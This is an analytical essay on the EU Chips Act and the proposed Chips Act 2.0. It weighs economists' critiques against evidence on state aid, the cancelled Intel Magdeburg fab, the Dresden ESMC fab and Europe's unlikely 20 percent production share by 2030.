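In its summary, *Proposal for the Chips Act 2.0* (2026), the European Commission promises both to keep the EU "an indispensable player in the value chain" and to build capacity in cutting-edge chips. Indispensability is also one of the criteria for the new "strategic projects" that would receive priority. All 27 EU governments had called for a stronger Chips Act in the Semicon Coalition declaration of September 2025, which Poitiers and Schenk cite as support for their approach. But the signatories included the governments that want Europe to produce advanced chips, so the declaration does not settle what indispensability should mean in practice.

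Several changes come close to what Poitiers asked for. The first-of-a-kind rule would explicitly cover the whole value chain, including materials, equipment, packaging and design work linked to manufacturing. The Commission and the European Semiconductor Board would map the industry, but mainly to find Europe's weaknesses. Poitiers and Schenk also want to know where others depend on Europe. Separately from the bill, the EU is putting €525 million into European chip designers, according to Euronews' *EU bets €525 million on home-grown chip designers* (2026). Poitiers and Weil wanted this kind of spending, but the amount is only about half of what a single complex chip can cost to develop.

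The Commission would do more than Poitiers and Schenk to increase demand for European chips. It proposes a forum where chip users can pool their needs, and it would let public buyers consider security of supply as well as price. Companies seeking support would have to show how they will reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers. Poitiers and Schenk agree that European chips will need buyers willing to pay more, but warn that buy-European conditions create paperwork, distort markets and may achieve little where governments buy few chips.

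The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the Commission's impact assessments, rejected the first version of this one in January 2026 and accepted a revised version in March with reservations. It found that the measure to favour "trusted chips" was still too vague to assess, and that the Commission had not sufficiently analysed the risk of spending money inefficiently.

Poitiers and the Commission disagree most clearly over a leading-edge factory. The Commission gives "the highest priority" to a facility that would make leading-edge chips and combine several small chips, known as chiplets, in one package. Pilot production could start between 2030 and 2033. The Commission had considered an option in which the EU would support research and skills, put no new money into mass production, and rely on foreign companies for leading-edge factories. That option was closer to Poitiers's position,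 although it lacked his focus on chokepoints.

The 20 percent target also remains in place. It is part of a separate EU programme, the Digital Decade, and the Commission writes that the new law should help to meet it. Europe's share of world production would still be one measure of the law's success, whereas Poitiers and Schenk wanted to move beyond "simplistic targets". The new facility could contribute little by 2030, because even its pilot production would start that year at the earliest.

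Poitiers's old complaint about ambitions without money also applies to the new proposal. The Commission budgets about €70 million for a supply-chain information platform, but it can request money for the strategic projects only later, from the 2028–2034 EU budget. In a position paper of 5 November, *Multiannual Financial Framework 2028-2034* (2026), the European chip industry's association, ESIA, was still asking for dedicated funds in that budget.

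The proposal is not yet law. It went to the Parliament's industry committee, according to the European Parliament's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026), and national ministers debated it on 24 September, according to the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council* (2026). The European Committee of the Regions, the EU's advisory body for regional and local governments, adopted an opinion on 2 December asking for simpler procedures and less paperwork, according to its *Chips Act 2.0*. The Parliament and the ministers must both approve the text before it can replace the 2023 Act.

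## How the Act was received and what it has achieved

Other researchers shared Poitiers and Weil's doubts about the 20 percent target and leading-edge fabs, but disagreed about what Europe should do instead.

### Critics and defenders

In October 2022 Zach Meyers of the Centre for European Reform attacked the Act as "chip nationalism". He agreed with Poitiers that Europe had few customers for leading-edge chips and could not outspend its rivals. China had spent hundreds of billions of dollars trying to make 70 percent of its own chips by 2025 and had reached only 16 percent. But his proposal relied more on companies and trade agreements than Poitiers's did. European firms would sign long-term purchase contracts with plants in Asia and the United States, at their own expense. Partner governments would promise not to restrict exports in a crisis, in exchange for Europe staying out of the subsidy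 race.

Meyers also doubted that controlling chokepoints makes a country safe. Firms from a single region hold more than 65 percent of the market in over 50 steps of the value chain, so removing one or two dependencies would not protect Europe from pressure. ASML's monopoly had not helped the EU resist American demands over sales to China. This is a serious objection to the strategy Poitiers and Schenk proposed in 2026, and the Nexperia dispute has since strengthened the objection.

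Poitiers's history is less reliable. He wrote that European firms made nearly half of the world's chips in the 1990s, and he took the decline since then as a sign of lasting disadvantage. In a 2024 paper for interface, Kleinhans traces a similar figure of 44 percent to an American industry report that left out smaller fabs. According to Kleinhans, Europe's share of world capacity never passed 15 percent in the past 40 years. A 20 percent share would therefore have been a record for Europe, at least by capacity.

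Hancké and Garcia Calvo argue in *Mister Chips goes to Brussels* that industrial policy can succeed only if a region has companies that are already competitive or close to it, and if the policy suits the region's institutions. They recommend that Europe focus on parts of the industry where it can use its skilled workforce and strong research and does not start behind. This is consistent with Poitiers's wish to build on ASML and chip research, but less consistent with his wish to fund chip design, where Europe starts far behind.

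Kleinhans comes closest to Poitiers's current position. He credits the Act with making politicians pay attention to chips, but calls it a collection of initiatives without a strategy. He argues that a domestic production target, which might make sense for steel or vaccines, does not suit chips, because a memory fab cannot make power chips and a chip designed for TSMC's 7 nm process cannot simply move to Samsung's. Even with 20 percent of world capacity, Europe would need foreign fabs for most kinds of chips. He recommends learning from Japan, which aims for "strategic indispensability". To that end, a state-backed Japanese fund bought JSR, a leading supplier of the light-sensitive chemicals used in lithography.

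Poitiers and Schenk also base their strategy on indispensability, but they cite Kleinhans's paper on European demand and the lack of specialised officials, not on that idea. They differ from Kleinhans over who should act first. He expected a second Chips Act to change little and wanted national governments to work out their own aims. He noted that Germany was likely to spend more than €20 billion on a handful of fabs "without a single page of semiconductor strategy".

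The Act's defenders were mainly companies that stood to gain from it and governments that had adopted it. The industry association SEMI (2025) called it "a bold and timely response" to Europe's dependence on foreign production. But according to Lotito, SEMI also complained of slow procedures and of a first-of-a-kind rule that favoured fabs over design, equipment and materials. In the Commission's public consultation, 89 percent of respondents said the research pillar met its objectives, although only 13 percent said it did so fully. In their September 2025 declaration, all 27 national governments called for a stronger Act but dismissed the existing target as "unrealistic and too broad".

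### Where the money has gone

Estimates of what the Act has mobilised range from under €14 billion to more than €80 billion because they count different things. Poitiers and Schenk gave the lowest estimate in their May 2026 analysis for Bruegel, counting €13.75 billion of approved state aid using Commission data from December 2025. They compare this with the €43 billion of public investment the Act was meant to stimulate and conclude that the Act has underdelivered.

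The comparison is too harsh because the €43 billion also covered the research pillar and an Important Project of Common European Interest (IPCEI) for microelectronics, which the Commission approved in 2023 with €8.1 billion of state aid. Poitiers and Schenk must have left that project out of their count. According to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025), the first four factories alone had approval for €10.2 billion. Counting all the parts, the European Commission puts commitments at close to 80 percent of the €43 billion, or roughly €34 billion.

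Total investment in the subsidised factories is larger, because it includes the companies' own money. By November 2025 the European Commission had approved aid for eleven factories with over €32 billion of public and private investment. On 17 November 2026, the Commission's *Commission marks more than 20 investments to boost semiconductor supply* gave a total of over €33 billion under more than 20 decisions. The number of decisions had nearly doubled but the total had barely risen, so the newer projects are probably small. Adding the IPCEI's €20 billion or so gives about €52 billion, some of it for research rather than production. The Commission's highest figure, more than €80 billion, also includes projects that companies have only announced or are still preparing.

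The Commission also says that annual investment has risen to five times its earlier level. Its own averages are €2.1 billion a year before the Act and €8.5 billion since, a fourfold increase. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier one covers private investment and the later one includes public money. Without state aid, the later figure is just under €5 billion a year, a little more than twice the earlier average. This is still a clear increase, but it consists of approved plans rather than finished factories.

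Companies appear to have been getting better terms. The 14 large recipients in the auditors' sample put in about €2.65 of their own money for each euro of public money in 2014–2020, but only about €1.53 in 2021–2027. This fits Poitiers's warning that chipmakers can play governments off against one another, although more of the recent money goes to factories, which may simply need more support.

Some evidence also supports his and García-Herrero's concern about poorer countries. Nine of the first eleven approved factories are in Germany, Italy or France, and the other two are in Austria and the Czech Republic. Money from the research pillar is spread more widely, with a competence centre in every member state.

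The design support that Poitiers and Weil wanted most has been slow to arrive. The five main pilot lines have €3.7 billion of public funding and were due to reach full capacity by the end of 2026. The online design platform was due to take its first users only in the second half of that year. By contrast, one of the Chips Fund's two parts spent its whole €300 million budget on 24 start-ups in under two years. The Commission takes this as evidence that the budget was too small. Lotito points out that nobody has checked whether these start-ups grew faster or raised more private money than those the fund turned down.

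### Magdeburg and Dresden

Intel's Magdeburg fab was the Act's best chance of leading-edge production. Intel announced the plan in March 2022 and intended to make chips there at 1.5 nm. The German government raised its subsidy offer from €6.8 billion to €10 billion, but Intel paused the project in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025, along with a plant in Wrocław, Poland, meant mainly to assemble and test Magdeburg's chips.

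Intel's new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, gave a lack of committed customers as a main reason for cancelling the Magdeburg fab. The fab was to work purely as a foundry, so it would have depended entirely on other companies' orders. The Commission accepts in its evaluation that the planned output did not match Europe's chip market. But Intel was also losing money and market share and cutting jobs, and building in Europe was expensive. According to the market research firm IDC, the same capital investment costs 45% more in the EU than in Taiwan. A healthier company might have built the fab and waited for customers. The cancellation therefore supports Poitiers's warning about relying on Intel at least as much as his argument about demand.

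The fab in Dresden has gone better. It belongs to ESMC, a joint venture led by TSMC with Bosch, Infineon and NXP as partners, and will cost more than €10 billion. In June 2026 the Commission said the project was on track to start production in late 2027 and reach full capacity in 2029. The fab will make 12 to 28 nm chips, mainly for carmakers and other industrial users. ESMC has promised to put German and other EU orders first in a supply crisis.

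TSMC chose older processes for Europe rather than its leading-edge ones, and took three European chipmakers as partners. This may be better evidence about European demand than Intel's retreat, though TSMC may also have wanted to keep its newest technology in Taiwan.

Dresden also shows a gap in Poitiers's critique, which concentrates on leading-edge fabs even though most of the factory aid has gone to other kinds of plant. Three of the first eleven projects are for silicon carbide wafers or power devices, used for example in electric cars, and two are for advanced packaging. These are much closer to Europe's existing strengths than Magdeburg was. Of the 13 planned or approved first-of-a-kind factories the auditors looked at, only two were for chips below 5 nm, and the company behind them had already put both on hold.

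### Europe's share in 2030

The auditors adopted Special Report 12/2025 in February 2025 and published it in April. According to Evertiq's *Europe's semiconductor target appears out of reach* (2025), they concluded that the EU was very unlikely to reach 20 percent and that its share would rise from 9.8 percent in 2022 to only 11.7 percent by 2030. In its 2026 evaluation, the Commission expects a share of about 8 percent.

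These figures measure different things. The target, as written, is for the value of leading-edge chips made in Europe. The auditors' forecast, which comes from the Commission's own 2024 progress report, is for revenue across the whole value chain, including equipment and chemicals. The 8 percent in the evaluation is Europe's share of manufacturing capacity. None of them directly measures how close Europe is to the target, but the capacity figures give an idea of how large the problem is.

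IDC expects EU capacity to grow by more than 38 percent by 2030 once the approved plants are running. World capacity should grow at a similar rate, so Europe's share would stay near 8 percent. If world capacity grows by 38 percent, Europe would need about 3.5 times its present capacity to reach a 20 percent share (0.20 × 1.38 ÷ 0.08). Current plans would give it about 1.4 times, so it would have to add more than six times as much capacity as it now plans to.

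ASML estimated in 2022 that reaching a 20 percent share would take €251 billion of capital spending by 2030. The auditors cite a forecast of €147 billion of such spending in the EU up to 2032. Even a 20 percent share of capacity would not meet the target if the new plants mostly made mature chips. These chips earn less than AI processors, so the Commission accepts that Europe's share of revenue could fall even if its share of capacity holds. The auditors' July 2024 forecast of a rising revenue share may therefore be too optimistic.

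The Commission defends the Act by arguing that Europe has had to grow quickly just to hold its position. It had expected the world market to double, and it told the European Parliament that EU production should more than double by 2030. It also cites an IDC estimate that Europe's share would have fallen from 8.5 to 5.9 percent without the Act. Preventing such a fall would be an achievement, even though the target is out of reach.

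But nobody can know what would have happened without the Act, and some of the subsidised projects might have gone ahead anyway. The auditors see a particular risk of this where companies can start work before the Commission approves their aid, since this favours projects that could proceed without it. IDC's starting point of 8.5 percent also differs from the 9.8 percent in the auditors' series, although both figures are for revenue and come from IDC's work for the Commission. The gap between 8.5 and 5.9 percent is best read as a rough estimate.

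The evaluation covers only the two years to November 2025, and a fab takes longer than that to build. The Commission calls this limitation "rather marginal". Lotito considers it central, because two years is too short a time to measure output, dependence on imports or protection against shortages. He adds that the Commission filled the gap partly with forecasts it had prepared for Chips Act 2.0, which mixes evidence about the old law with expectations of the new one.

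### How the objections have held up

Poitiers and Weil were right that the EU could not reach its target with the money available. The Council of the European Union, which represents the national governments, welcomed the auditors' report, and the Commission now calls the target challenging. Poitiers and Weil also claimed that spending enough to reach the target would be a waste. This remains untested because no government tried to spend that much.

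The evidence on customers mostly supports Poitiers and Weil, but it is thin. In a Commission survey from July 2022, 43 European companies expected to need mainly chips of 65 to 90 nm over the following two years. That forecast is too short to judge demand for a fab that might open in 2030. The 2026 evaluation does not fill this gap, because its survey of industrial users received only seven replies and it does not estimate future demand by type of chip. The AI boom has made leading-edge chips far more valuable than Poitiers and Weil expected in 2021, so a European fab might now find customers abroad. However, the planned Magdeburg fab had not secured enough customers by July 2025, when the boom was well under way.

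The warning about overcapacity has not come true for the industry as a whole. World chip sales were $555 billion in 2021 and are forecast to reach more than two and a half times that in 2026. But much of this growth comes from AI chips, and the total can hide weak sales of chips for cars and machines. García-Herrero and Poitiers expected a glut mainly in chips that are easy to copy, and governments have since begun to worry about the same part of the market. In April 2024 the EU and the United States warned that state support elsewhere could distort the market for mature chips. China was expanding its production of them and already supplied over 30 percent of the EU's imports.

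The auditors, however, found that European demand for mature chips was growing faster than local chipmakers could meet it. If that continues, a plant like the one in Dresden could do well even in a crowded world market, provided European buyers do not choose cheaper Chinese chips. The factories approved under the Act will mostly reach full production at the end of the decade, and it will not be clear until then whether governments built too many.

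The EU has never used the Act's crisis powers. Priority orders cannot start before 2028, because the plants that would have to accept them are not yet running, and the Commission has not written the detailed rules. It is also still preparing its procedures for joint purchasing. Export controls, which Poitiers and Weil opposed, are not among the three emergency tools the evaluation lists.

Some disruptions since 2023 did not count as crises because they hit industries outside the Act's list of critical sectors. The list includes energy, transport, health and defence but does not name car manufacturing, whose chip shortage had prompted the Act. During the Nexperia dispute the Commission set up a small task force with experts from eight countries, because coordinating all 27 member states would have been too slow.

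Poitiers and Weil's main objection, that a fab cannot easily switch to whatever chip is missing, has not really been tested. The auditors share the concern, noting that a production line needs time to requalify even when it switches between seemingly similar products. Once the Dresden fab opens, priority orders could at least help the companies that buy its chips somewhat.
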